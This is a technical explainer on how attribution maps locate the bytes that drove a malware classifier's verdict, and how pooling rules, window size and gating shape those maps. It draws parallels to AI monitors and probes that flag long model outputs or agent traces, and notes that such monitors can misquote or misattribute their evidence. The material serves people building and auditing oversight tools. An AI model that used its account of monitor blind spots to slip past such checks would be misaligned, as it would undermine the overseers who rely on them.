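# Finding which part of a long input triggered a flag: byte-region attribution in malware classifiers as a model for AI outputs and traces

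## Long inputs with one verdict in malware detection and AI monitoring

A malware classifier decides whether a file is malicious software. Some classifiers read the file as a plain sequence of bytes and return one verdict on the whole file. Byte-region attribution identifies the parts of the file that produced that verdict. People who oversee AI systems now face much the same task when a monitor flags a long answer or an agent's trace, because they have to find the part that caused the flag. A monitor is any system that reads an AI's output, actions or internal activations and can raise a flag, which is a decision that the input needs action or review. A trace is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

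*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) presents MalConv, a neural network that reads whole Windows programs of two million bytes and more. The paper cites an estimate that an analyst can need over ten hours to characterise one program. A classifier can rank the files in the analyst's queue so that the worst come first, but this doesn't shorten the analysis of any single file unless the classifier also shows where in the file to look. Raff and colleagues listed help with the analysis of flagged files among their design aims. The reviewer of an agent trace with thousands of steps has a similar problem, with the advantage that much of a trace reads as ordinary language.

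### The layout of a Windows program

A map of a file means little to an analyst until they know which named parts of the file the highlighted bytes belong to. Windows programs follow the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Microsoft (2017) defines in a public specification. The table shows an invented 4,000-byte program in this format.

| Bytes | Region | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | DOS header and stub | A tiny MS-DOS program, there for compatibility, and a pointer to the PE header |
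| 128–375 | PE header | A four-byte signature; the COFF header (processor type, number of sections, time stamp); the optional header (where execution starts, a checksum, where to find various tables) |
| 376–495 | Section table | Three entries of 40 bytes, each with the name, size and position of a section |
| 512–1,811 | Code (.text) | Machine instructions |
| 2,048–2,247 | Data (.data) | Global variables and the names of the Windows functions that the code calls |
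| 2,560–3,459 | Resources (.rsrc) | An icon |
| 3,584–3,999 | Overlay | Bytes that somebody appended after the last section |

Despite its name, the "optional" header is required in every program. The gaps between the rows are padding. By default, a section starts at a multiple of 512 bytes and takes up a multiple of 512 on disk, so 1,300 bytes of code occupy 1,536. The unused bytes at the end of a section are called slack bytes. This small file has 688 bytes of padding in all, about a sixth of its size. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* that malware authors can freely modify slack and overlay, because the format tolerates changes there.

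The order of the rows is mostly convention. Only the DOS header has a fixed place, and pointers give the locations of the rest. As Raff and colleagues explain, a developer can move whole sections, or reorder the functions inside the code, and the program still runs the same way if the addresses are correct. A classifier therefore gains little from learning that byte 1,100 is suspicious, and has to recognise content wherever it appears.

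Packing changes the layout much more. A packer compresses or encrypts the original program and wraps it in a new file. When the user starts the new file, it [extracts the original and executes it](#).

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) lists legitimate reasons for packing a program, including smaller downloads and protection against piracy and competitors. Packing the example file turns its code and function names into a block that resembles random noise. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) explains that the headers stay readable because Windows needs them to run the file. An attribution map of the packed file can mark the noise-like block, the unpacking routine or the headers, but it can't mark the harmful instructions as such, because the file no longer contains them in readable form.

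Packing is also poor evidence of malice. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) ran a detection tool on 200,000 Windows programs. It classified 76.2 percent of the malicious programs and 73.1 percent of the benign ones as packed, a category that included protectors and installers. Packing rates also differ widely between malware families. In the commercial feed used in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), some families had 99 percent of their samples packed and others had none.

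Benign and malicious files in training collections often differ in incidental ways, such as whether they are packed, and the classifier learns those differences. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained classifiers on features extracted from files and then examined the most important features by hand. In one experiment every benign file was unpacked and every malicious file packed. The top feature in four of five runs was the string "QQSV", which occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Those letters are four common machine instructions read as text. The classifier treated them as evidence that a file was benign because packing hides such instructions. When the benign files were all packed too, the classifier relied on fragments of digital certificates instead.

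Mohammed and Zhang attribute 85 to 90 percent of the important features to packing, compilers, certificates and text strings, and the rest to behaviour. Their classifiers did not read raw bytes, so the percentage does not transfer to classifiers that do, but those classifiers could also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the harm. "QQSV" is a shortcut in the code section, where a highlight would look convincing to an analyst.

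### Training with one label per file

A byte classifier begins with an embedding, a table that turns each byte value into a short list of learned numbers. Raw values would mislead the network, since byte 200 is no closer in meaning to byte 201 than to byte 7. The network then computes local scores for windows, which are fixed-length stretches of, say, 500 bytes. Pooling merges the local scores, for instance by keeping the highest, and a final layer turns the result into a probability of malware:

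$$p = f\big(\mathrm{pool}(s(w_1), s(w_2), \dots, s(w_n))\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is a window, $s$ computes its local scores and $f$ is the final layer. The example file has eight such windows. Training compares $p$ with the file's label $y$, which is 1 for malware and 0 for benign, commonly through the loss

$$L = -\big(y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big).$$

The loss $L$ does not depend on where in the file the network found its evidence. If one network reacts to a harmful routine in the third window and another reacts to an oddity in the headers, but both output the same $p$, they have the same loss. Raff and colleagues write that there is "only one error signal" for two million steps, whereas a translation model gets a correction at every word. Over many files, a network can still learn which contents go with which label, but it never gets a correction for reacting to the wrong place.

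One way to train on long files is to cut each file into pieces and give every piece the file's label. Raff and colleagues tried this with pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes. The models reached accuracies of up to 95 percent on the training data but often only 65 to 80 percent on new data. On average, one in ten models converged to a usable result. Much of a malicious program is standard code that any program needs, so most of the copied labels were noise, and the models memorised the pieces.

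Machine learning has a name for this setting: multiple-instance learning. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, survey the field. The training data come in bags, each bag holds several instances, and only the bag has a label. With the file as the bag and its windows as the instances, the standard assumption is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one instance is:

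$$Y = \max_i y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a malicious window and 0 otherwise. There is a looser, collective assumption for cases where it takes several instances together to make a bag positive. Carbonneau and colleagues illustrate it with traffic: one car in a picture is no traffic jam. Malware can fit either description. A routine that encrypts a victim's documents may be enough by itself, but code that reads saved passwords and code that opens a network connection both occur in honest programs, and the harm may lie in the combination. In that case no single window is the right answer.

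A classifier can be accurate on bags but poor on instances. It could label every file correctly while reacting to the headers in each malicious file and missing the harmful routine. The reverse also happens. If a classifier flags a file whenever it finds one positive window, and it misjudges 1 percent of the windows in every benign file, it is right about 99 percent of benign windows and wrong about every benign file. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances. A malware detector's accuracy on whole files is therefore no evidence that it highlights the right parts of them.

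Labels for individual instances would show which ones are malicious, but they take a lot of work to produce and are sometimes ambiguous. *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure* (2017) treats a computer as the bag and its network connections as the instances, because labelling individual connections was impractical. There were too many connections, and a malicious browser plug-in's traffic carries the identity of the browser, which is a legitimate program.

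### Two kinds of AI monitor

A label on an AI output can also apply to the whole text without identifying the part that triggered it. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, detect harmful responses from models that take both images and text. Their label covers the whole response, although most of its tokens (words or pieces of words) may be neutral, so they treat the response as a bag and each token's internal representation as an instance. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) uses the same approach for false statements and selects the highest-scoring tokens in each sequence.

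Li and Zhan's detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. Like a byte classifier, it computes a result for each position and merges the results into one verdict. Other language models labeled its training data by judging complete responses, and no one marked which tokens were harmful.

The other kind of monitor is a language model that reads the trace as text and writes its judgement. It can name the offending passage in the same reply, but it generates that passage rather than copying it directly from the trace. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a critic model reads an answer and returns the fragments it considers false. It sometimes paraphrases or expands them, so the method needs another step to match them to the original wording. The method also collects several critiques per answer because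 a single one is unreliable. The paper is about factual errors in answers, not harmful actions in traces, but a monitor could misquote a trace in the same way, and even a passage it quotes exactly may not be what caused the verdict.

### Three questions about a highlighted region

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it pushed the verdict toward or away from a flag, often measured against a reference input such as an empty file. An attribution is faithful if it correctly identifies what the classifier used, whether or not those parts are harmful. Ground truth is an independent record of which parts are malicious or harmful, such as the notes of an analyst who has reverse-engineered the program.

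A faithful attribution shows only which parts of the input the classifier used, though a highlight may seem to also show which parts are harmful and where a reviewer should look first. Determining harm requires ground truth, and the best place to start depends on what the reviewer has to decide.

Bytes can push a classifier towards a malware verdict without being malicious themselves. In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) trained three byte classifiers and computed attributions for the WannaCry worm. In two of them, a header checksum of zero pushed the verdict towards malware. In the third, the related feature was a non-zero checksum, which pushed the verdict towards benign. According to Microsoft, Windows validates the checksum at load time only for drivers and certain system libraries, so an ordinary program runs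 without a correct one. The field is useful to a classifier because a large fraction of malware has an incorrect checksum.

In the example file, the checksum occupies bytes 216 to 219. Suppose the classifier flags the file because the checksum is zero, and a routine at bytes 1,100 to 1,399 encrypts the user's documents. A faithful map would mark the checksum, while the ground truth is the routine, with no overlap between them. An analyst should start with the code to find out what the program does, but with the checksum to decide whether to trust the flag, because the classifier might also flag a harmless program whose checksum is zero. A map that always marked the code section would match the ground truth better than the faithful map does, but it would reveal nothing about the classifier.

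If the map can mark only whole windows of 500 bytes, it marks bytes 0 to 499, which include the DOS stub, both parts of the PE header and the entire section table. Only four of those bytes drove the verdict, and the other 496 are highlighted because the designers chose a 500-byte window.

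## How the pooling layer decides which regions can be highlighted

The length of a window limits how finely a map can mark a file. Pooling has a larger effect, because it determines which windows can receive credit for the verdict and how that credit is divided among them. MalConv is a good place to start because it has only one layer of filters between the bytes and the pooling step.

### From bytes to a verdict in MalConv

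The network in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* reads up to 2,000,000 bytes and computes its verdict in four steps.

1. The embedding replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, so a window of 500 bytes becomes 4,000 numbers.
2. Two banks of 128 filters process each window. A filter multiplies the 4,000 numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. The network then squeezes the second bank's output to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, $\sigma$, and multiplies the first bank's output by it. For filter $k$ and window $w_i$ this gives the local value $h_k(i) = a_k(i)\,\sigma(b_k(i))$. The filters advance 500 bytes at a time (their stride), so the windows do not overlap, and a full-length input has 4,000 of them.
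3. Global max pooling keeps each filter's highest value in the whole file, $z_k = \max_i h_k(i)$, and discards the other 3,999.
4. The output layers turn the 128 remaining values into one score for "malicious" and one for "benign", and then into probabilities.

Nearly all of the network's learned parameters are in the second step. For *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 malware detectors, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained a version of MalConv with 1,067,529 parameters. About 98 percent of them are in the two filter banks.

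The receptive field of a local value, meaning the part of the input that can affect it, is exactly one window. If a window's 500 bytes move to another window position, the filters produce the same values there, but a shift of less than a full window can change them. The encryption routine in the example file occupies bytes 1,100 to 1,399 and fits inside the third window. If a developer inserts 300 bytes in front of it, the window boundary at byte 1,500 splits the routine, and the filters may not produce the old values for either half.

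The paper gives two reasons for taking the maximum. Many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging would dilute them among thousands of uninformative windows. The maximum also produces sparser maps, which a person can check by hand.

### Why a map marks at most 128 windows

Many attribution methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the verdict changes after a tiny change to one of the values behind it. Let $i_k^*$ be the window where filter $k$ has its highest value. A tiny change to the filter's value in any other window leaves the maximum as it was, so

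$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_k(i)} = \begin{cases} \partial p/\partial z_k & \text{if } i = i_k^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each filter's gradient reaches only one window, the one where the filter peaks. With 128 filters, at most 128 of the 4,000 windows can have a nonzero gradient, which is 64,000 of 2,000,000 bytes, or 3.2 percent. The share is lower whenever several filters peak in the same window. This limit doesn't restrict short files. The 4,000-byte example has only eight windows, so 128 filters could mark all of them.

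The limit applies to the gradient at the file itself. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the file. It can highlight more windows because a different window may have the highest value partway along the path.

Max pooling also compares the windows that end up with zero gradient. Each of these windows had a value below the maximum, perhaps only slightly, and a large enough change to its bytes could make its value the new maximum.

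*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* builds its maps on an older method for images. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the class activation map for networks with average pooling. At each location, it multiplies every filter's local value by that filter's weight for a class and adds up the products. Under average pooling every location contributes. With max pooling, only the winning windows remain in the sum:

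$$M_c(i) = \sum_{k\,:\,i_k^* = i} w_k^c\, h_k(i)$$

Here $w_k^c$ is the effect of filter $k$'s pooled value on the score for class $c$. The MalConv paper calls the result a sparse class activation map, or sparse-CAM.

### The regions marked in 224 files

The paper computed these maps for 224 randomly selected test files and counted the file region in which each marked window lay.

| Region | Map for "malicious" | Map for "benign" |
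|---|---|---|
| PE header | 15,871 (61%) | 11,183 (58%) |
| Resources (.rsrc) | 3,315 (13%) | 2,653 (14%) |
| Code (.text, CODE) | 3,493 (13%) | 2,919 (15%) |
| Data (.data, .rdata) | 1,052 (4%) | 666 (3%) |
| Packed content (UPX1) | 697 (3%) | 596 (3%) |
| Other | 1,804 (7%) | 1,273 (7%) |
| Total | 26,232 | 19,290 |

An earlier model of short byte sequences, trained on the same data, drew almost all its information from the header. The paper therefore interprets MalConv's lower header share, 58 to 61 percent, as a sign that MalConv uses a wider range of evidence. Researchers disagree about whether even that share reflects the files or the architecture.

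The percentages count the filters that peak in a region, not the area highlighted. In the map for "malicious", the header has about 71 marks per file. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the header is usually one continuous stretch of under 400 bytes, and that several filters often peak there together. A stretch that short touches only one or two windows, so the count can reach 71 only if a window is counted once for every filter that peaks in it. On the map, the header may therefore be a single highlighted block, with dozens of others elsewhere.

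The two columns also overlap. With 128 filters and 224 files there can be at most 28,672 winners, and the two totals together are far above that, so many windows must appear in both maps. This can happen because each class has its own score, and the verdict depends only on the difference between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{mal}} - s_{\text{ben}})}}$$

A window that adds 0.5 to both scores appears in both maps but doesn't affect the verdict. So an analyst who wants to know what pushed a file towards "malicious" needs a map of the difference between the two scores.

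The same problem weakens a finding about packing. Windows from UPX1, a section in files packed with the common packer UPX, appear in both columns. The paper therefore suggests that MalConv may not have equated packed files with malicious ones. But if the same UPX1 windows raised both scores, the counts don't show which score they raised more.

### Two strong windows among eight

To see the effect of pooling, suppose a single filter is applied to a file with eight windows. Its local value is 0.1 in six windows, 3.0 in one and 2.9 in another. The last two might contain near-identical copies of a suspicious routine, with the small difference in value due to where the window boundaries fall.

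Mean pooling adds up the values and divides by the number of windows. Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which larger values get larger weights:

$$P = \sum_i s_i\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Top-N pooling averages the N highest values. *Viraliency* (2017), a paper on images, points out that this equals the maximum when N = 1 and the mean when N covers every value. The table gives each window's credit as its share of the pooled score. The deletion test lowers the window with value 3.0 to the background value of 0.1. The last column adds 792 more windows at 0.1.

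| Pooling | Score, 8 windows | Credit to the 3.0 and 2.9 windows | Fall in score if the 3.0 window drops to 0.1 | Score, 800 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.0 | 100% and 0% | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 46% and 45% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Softmax | 2.53 | 53% and 46% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Top 2 | 2.95 | 51% and 49% | 1.45 | 2.95 |

Under max pooling, one window gets all the credit, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.1 because the other copy takes its place. Removing the second copy alone doesn't change the score, and removing both lowers it by 2.9. A reviewer who sees one highlight, cleans up that part of the file and runs the classifier again will get almost the same score and may conclude that the map was wrong, even though it correctly showed which window supplied the maximum. If the two copies produced exactly equal values, the choice between them would be arbitrary. McFee,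 Salamon and Bello (2018) note in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* that most software selects one of the tied maxima at random.

Mean pooling gives the two copies almost equal credit, and the deletion test is consistent with this, since deletion lowers the score of 0.81 by 0.36, or 45 percent. Softmax pooling also gives both copies credit but behaves more like maximum pooling under deletion. The 3.0 window gets 53 percent of the credit, but removing it lowers the score by only 18 percent because most of its weight moves to the other copy.

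A gradient map of the softmax-pooled score also gives each background window a negative value, about −0.035. Raising the score of one of these 0.1 windows slightly would lower the pooled score, because that window would take weight away from the two strong ones. A map that colours positive and negative evidence differently would therefore show six windows of ordinary content as evidence that the file is benign, even though their bytes contain no such evidence and the negative sign comes from the weighted average.

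Top-2 pooling performs best here because the example happens to contain two copies. A third copy at 2.8 would get no credit.

### How length dilutes the evidence

The 800-window file contains the same suspicious content as the short file, but its mean is 0.11 instead of 0.81 and its softmax score is 0.22 instead of 2.53. The maximum is 3.0 for both. A threshold of 1.0 on the softmax score would flag the short file and pass the long one. A large set of icons in the resources would be enough to cause this, even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

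The division of credit also changes. With mean pooling, the two strong windows now get 7 percent of the credit between them, and the 798 background windows get the other 93 percent. With softmax pooling, the two strong windows still get 56 percent (30 for one and 26 for the other), and the background windows get 44 percent.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that softmax weights must shrink in this way. If all the inputs to the softmax lie within a fixed spread $\delta$, no single item among $n$ can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, because the numerator is at most the exponential of the highest input and the denominator is at least $n$ times the exponential of the lowest. In the example, $\delta$ is 2.9, so with 800 windows the limit is 2.3 percent, and the 3.0 window's actual weight is 2.2 percent. A steeper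 softmax delays the shrinking but can't prevent it as $n$ grows.

The limit is tighter when the local values are probabilities, because the spread is then at most 1. McFee and colleagues analyze this case for sound recordings. With $m$ windows, the highest possible weight is $e/(e + m - 1)$, which is 28 percent for eight windows and 0.07 percent for the 4,000 windows of a full MalConv input. At that length, softmax pooling is close to a plain average. Their remedy, auto-pooling, multiplies the values by a learned number $\alpha$ before computing the weights. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the mean, and a very large $\alpha$ approaches the maximum. One window can hold half the weight only if $\alpha$ is at least $\ln(m-1)$. This minimum is 1.9 for eight windows and 8.3 for 4,000, so an $\alpha$ that works for short inputs can be too small for long ones.

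Some weighting rules avoid the problem by giving low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies one such rule, α-entmax, which keeps a constant share of the weight on a fixed number of high-scoring items however long the sequence becomes. A map based on α-entmax would have blank areas like those in a max-pooled map, but could highlight more than one window.

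Probes that pool over the tokens of a language model's output face the same choice of rule.

### What pooling does during training

Training produces the local values, and pooling determines which windows training can correct. Under max pooling, a file's label adjusts each filter only through the window where that filter's value is highest. McFee and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem early in training, when local values are nearly random and the update depends on an arbitrary window. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which applies multiple-instance learning to the steps of a model's reasoning, likewise warns that giving all credit to a single instance can make training unstable.

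Sound detection allows a direct test because people have marked when each sound starts and stops in some recordings. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) trained the same network with five pooling rules on about 50,000 ten-second clips, labeled only with the vehicle and warning sounds each clip contained. It then checked the network's second-by-second predictions on 488 clips with exact times. Precision is the share of seconds marked by the network that were right, and recall is the share of true seconds that the network marked. F1 combines the two into one number.

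| Pooling | F1 for the whole clip | Precision by second | Recall by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
| Softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 |

The network trained with the maximum missed almost three quarters of the seconds that contained a sound, because training did not reward it for finding more than one occurrence in a clip. The network trained with the mean was the best of the five at labelling whole clips but located sounds with the lowest precision, because a positive label raises the values of all parts of the clip equally, including the silent ones.

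Linear softmax takes a weighted average of the local values, using each value as its own weight. In a clip with a positive label, its gradient raises local values above half the clip's score and lowers those below half, which pushes them towards a clear yes or no. Wang and colleagues recommend linear softmax for this reason.

Attention pooling learns the weights separately from the local predictions, which causes trouble in clips with a negative label. The network can keep the clip's score low by moving weight onto moments with low local predictions, leaving high predictions elsewhere uncorrected. Wang and colleagues show this happening in a clip with no bus. The network classified the whole clip correctly, but its local predictions were positive for a bus over two seconds. An attribution map drawn from the attention weights would mark different parts of the clip than one drawn from the local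 predictions.

These figures come from clips with a hundred frames. A program can have thousands of windows, and the harmful part may be a much smaller share of them, so a classifier trained with mean pooling would probably mark even more harmless content.

### Finding the winning windows first

The original MalConv needed 128 gigabytes of graphics memory for training, mostly to store local values that max pooling then discarded. In 2020, Raff and colleagues removed this requirement with a method they call fixed-memory pooling. For a file of $T$ bytes and windows of $W$ bytes, the method works as follows.

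1. With gradient computation switched off, the program divides the file into overlapping chunks of $3W$ bytes, at most $T/(2W)$ of them.
2. In each chunk it finds every filter's highest value and its position in the file.
3. It compares these with the highest values so far and keeps the better ones.
4. After the last chunk, it copies the winning windows into a new, short sequence, at most one window per filter, and runs the network on that sequence with gradients switched on.

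With 128 filters and 512-byte windows, the short sequence has at most 65,536 bytes, whether the file has two million or 271 million, the length of the longest file in Raff and colleagues' data. Memory use fell to 1.1 gigabytes, and the time for one pass through the training data from over 21 hours to 70 minutes. The short sequence gives the same output and gradients as the whole file. But joining windows that were not neighbours could in principle create a new pattern at the seam with a higher value than the file's true maximum. Raff and colleagues never observed this, and they describe a slightly slower variant that rules it out.

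The method demonstrates the sparsity argument in practice, since the network learns from a file only through the winning windows. It would not work with mean pooling, because every window would then have a gradient.

It also let a map highlight bytes past the first two megabytes, where the classifier had previously stopped reading. In the team's collection, 14.2 percent of files were longer than that. Accuracy barely changed when the network read whole files (91.1 percent, against 91.3 before). But the share of bytes the map can mark shrinks as files get longer, down to 0.02 percent of the longest file.

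Changing the window length from 500 to 512 bytes also improves the maps. The new length matches the default spacing of sections, so a highlighted window no longer mixes the end of the header with the start of the code.

### When distant content decides whether a window counts

MalConv can't combine evidence from different places until after pooling, when only the filters' maxima remain. Raff and colleagues use encryption to show why this matters. Code that encrypts data is a sign of ransomware, but it is much less suspicious in a program that never accesses the file system. The encryption code and any code that accesses the file system may be far apart in the file.

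Their solution, global channel gating, adds a second network that reads the whole file and summarises it in a context vector $\bar{g}$. At each position $t$, the first network has a vector $x_t$ with one value per filter. The gate multiplies that vector by a single number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{GCG}_W(x_t, \bar{g}) = x_t \cdot \sigma\!\left(x_t^{\top} \tanh(W^{\top}\bar{g})\right)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix. The gate is close to 1 when the values at a position fit the context, which leaves them almost unchanged, and close to 0 when they don't, in which case the max pooling that follows probably won't select that position. In the eight-window example, a gate of 0.03 would reduce the 3.0 window to 0.09, below the background. If the other gates stayed close to 1, the highlight would move to the 2.9 window, even though no byte in either window had changed.

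Gating raised accuracy from 91.1 to 93.3 percent. The paper also traces the effect of gating in one malicious program, which contained web addresses for remote control, calls to Windows functions for internet access, and ordinary file-handling content. The addresses lay at least 6,122 bytes from the rest, too far for a filter with a receptive field of 256 bytes to cover both. Without the gate, three filters peaked at the addresses, three at the file-handling content and none at the internet functions. With the gate, ten peaked at the internet functions, six at the addresses and one at the file-handling content.

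This example covers one program and lists 17 of 256 filters, so it shows that the mechanism can work this way but not how often it does. Even so, it changes how to read a map of highlighted regions. In the original MalConv, a highlighted window's local values depend only on the bytes inside it, so those 500 bytes contain everything the filters responded to. In the gated network, the pooling layer selected the internet functions because of web addresses thousands of bytes away. An analyst who examines only the highlighted functions will miss those addresses and find code that many benign programs also contain.

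Fully explaining the verdict requires a second map showing which windows shaped the context vector. In the traced program, 12 context filters peaked at the addresses, six at the internet functions, and six at harmless content elsewhere. The second map doubles the maximum number of bytes that can receive credit, from 65,536 to 131,072, because each network has 256 filters that each cover 256 bytes.

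Raff and colleagues also trained the gated network on PDF files, where a person can more easily judge what it highlights. In one malicious file it marked an image that exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which was the attack. In another it marked a line that sets the page dimensions. The researchers could not say what was malicious about that line, but a web search for it turned up other malicious PDFs containing the same one. The tool that produced these files may have left it there.

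### Raw-byte detectors in 2026

Newer designs differ in how much of the file they read and in how they pool.

| Network | Bytes read | Final pooling |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,000,000 | Maximum |
| MalConv with gating | Whole file | Maximum |
| NGramConv | 512,000 | Maximum |
| AvastConv | 512,000 | Mean |
| Coull and Gardner's network | 102,400 | Maximum and mean, side by side |
| MalwareFormer | 50,000 | Mean |

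The evidence is mixed on which rule is more accurate. The MalConv paper found the maximum better. According to Raff and colleagues, researchers at the anti-virus company Avast found the opposite, with a 20 percent relative loss when they replaced the mean. However, the Avast researchers worked with files of at most 512 kilobytes. Dilution would explain part of the disagreement, since it does less damage in short files.

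Results from 2026 fit that explanation only loosely. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) compared three networks on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. The two that average were more accurate, with 98.4 percent for the paper's own MalwareFormer and 98.0 for AvastConv, against 95.7 for MalConv. In the comparison by Ponte and colleagues, which used ten times as many bytes, AvastConv had an F1 of 0.78 at deployment and MalConv 0.99. However, a variant of AvastConv with the same pooling reached 0.97 after training on files with randomly deleted bytes, so averaging can't be the whole reason for the low score.

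MalwareFormer is a transformer, a network whose layers let positions exchange information before the final average. As in the gated network, the value at each position therefore depends on more than the bytes at that position. The average also gives every position some credit, so MalwareFormer's maps lack both of the properties that made MalConv's maps easy to read.

*Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, August 2026) compares the gated MalConv with a system called Malformer, which does not rely on raw bytes alone. Malformer converts each program into an image, a sound wave, assembly code and a graph of function calls, and combines four transformers. On 20,154 test files, Malformer reached 98.3 percent accuracy and the gated MalConv 97.7 percent. On 18,872 files from a different collection, accuracy fell to 68.2 percent for Malformer and 51.6 percent for the gated MalConv. Two thirds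 of those files were malicious, so labeling every file malicious would have scored 66.7 percent. The published figures imply that both systems flagged more than 70 percent of the benign files.

Age has a similar effect. Ponte and colleagues trained all their models on programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs dated 2019 to 2022. MalConv's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.52, while a conventional model with hand-designed features fell from 0.99 to 0.78. NGramConv, which also uses max pooling, still scored 0.70, so max pooling alone does not explain how far MalConv's score fell.

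Raw-byte networks are thus competitive on files that resemble their training data and unreliable on others.

### Reading a map with the pooling rule in mind

On a long file, max pooling leaves most of a gradient map blank whatever the file contains. A blank code section may still be harmful, and the filters may even have responded strongly to it. A file with a single highlight may contain several suspicious places, because when a routine appears twice, the second copy is left blank. Mean pooling divides the gradient by the number of windows, so a long file shows faint colour across thousands of them, and the strength of a highlight can't be compared between a short file and a long one.

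Where a filter peaks depends on the bytes. If its highest value in a two-megabyte file lies in the import table, those 500 bytes produced a stronger response than any of the other 3,999 windows. If forty filters peak there, the classifier gets forty of its 128 inputs from that window. The gap between the highest value and the rest is also informative, but the usual map omits it. In the eight-window example, a list of local values would show that the second-highest was 2.9 and all the others were 0.1. MalConv already computes these values. Fixed-memory pooling discards them, but it could keep the five highest per filter with almost no overhead, and the analyst could then see duplicates that don't appear when only the maximum is kept.

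## Scoring each byte and adding the scores up into regions

The pooling rule limits which windows can receive credit for a verdict, but it doesn't score individual bytes or regions. An attribution method computes a score for each byte, and a grouping rule combines those scores into one for each region an analyst can name, such as the header or the code. A different attribution method or grouping rule can change which region scores highest, even when the classifier and the file stay the same.

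The choice of method depends first on how much access the examiner has to the detector. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) separates white-box methods, which use the network's learned parameters, from black-box methods, which only submit inputs and read the scores. A company can use either kind on its own detector, while an outside auditor of a commercial product often has only the scores. The auditor can also use those scores to train a copy of the detector, then apply white-box methods to the copy. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this, the copy and the original shared about 70 percent of their ten most important features for an Android malware detector and 55 percent for a PDF detector.

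### Why scoring starts after the embedding

White-box methods rely on gradients, but a byte has no gradient because it can't change by a tiny amount. The embedding table has a row for byte 77 and a row for byte 78 but nothing in between. The numbers in each row can change by tiny amounts, so the methods score those numbers instead (MalConv has eight per byte). *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) gives a general formula for attributing a verdict to the values at an intermediate layer of a network, and the embedding is the earliest layer where this formula works for bytes.

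The eight numbers for each byte mean nothing to an analyst separately, so the next step merges their scores into one. Coull and Gardner, whose networks have ten numbers per byte, add the scores up. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) takes the mean. Both rules rank the bytes in the same order, but the mean makes every MalConv score an eighth of the sum, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the verdict. Adding absolute values would be worse, because it would overstate a byte's effect. If one of the eight numbers gets +0.05, another gets −0.04 and the other six get zero, the byte pushed the classifier's score up by 0.01, but adding absolute values would give 0.09.

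Black-box methods avoid all this because they edit the bytes in the file and run the whole classifier again.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The score that takes the least compute is the gradient itself, sometimes multiplied by the corresponding value. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it describes only how the output responds to small changes to the file. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises with its input up to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output isn't zero. Similarly, when a classifier is 99.9 percent confident in its verdict, the gradients may be near zero even for the bytes that led to that verdict.

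Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed for images, works with the filters' local values instead of the input. It extends the class activation map to networks without average pooling. For each filter $k$ it averages the gradient of the raw "malicious" score $s$ over all $n$ windows, and uses the average as the filter's weight:

$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_k(i)}, \qquad M(i) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \beta_k\, h_k(i)\Big)$$

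Grad-CAM takes slightly less computation than a full gradient because the backward pass can stop at the filters. In *Seeing Malware Through the Eyes of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020), the security company CrowdStrike applied it to a network that reads PowerShell scripts character by character. The company made maps only for scripts that the network had classified correctly with more than 99.9 percent confidence, to avoid having to interpret maps from cases where the network was wrong or unsure.

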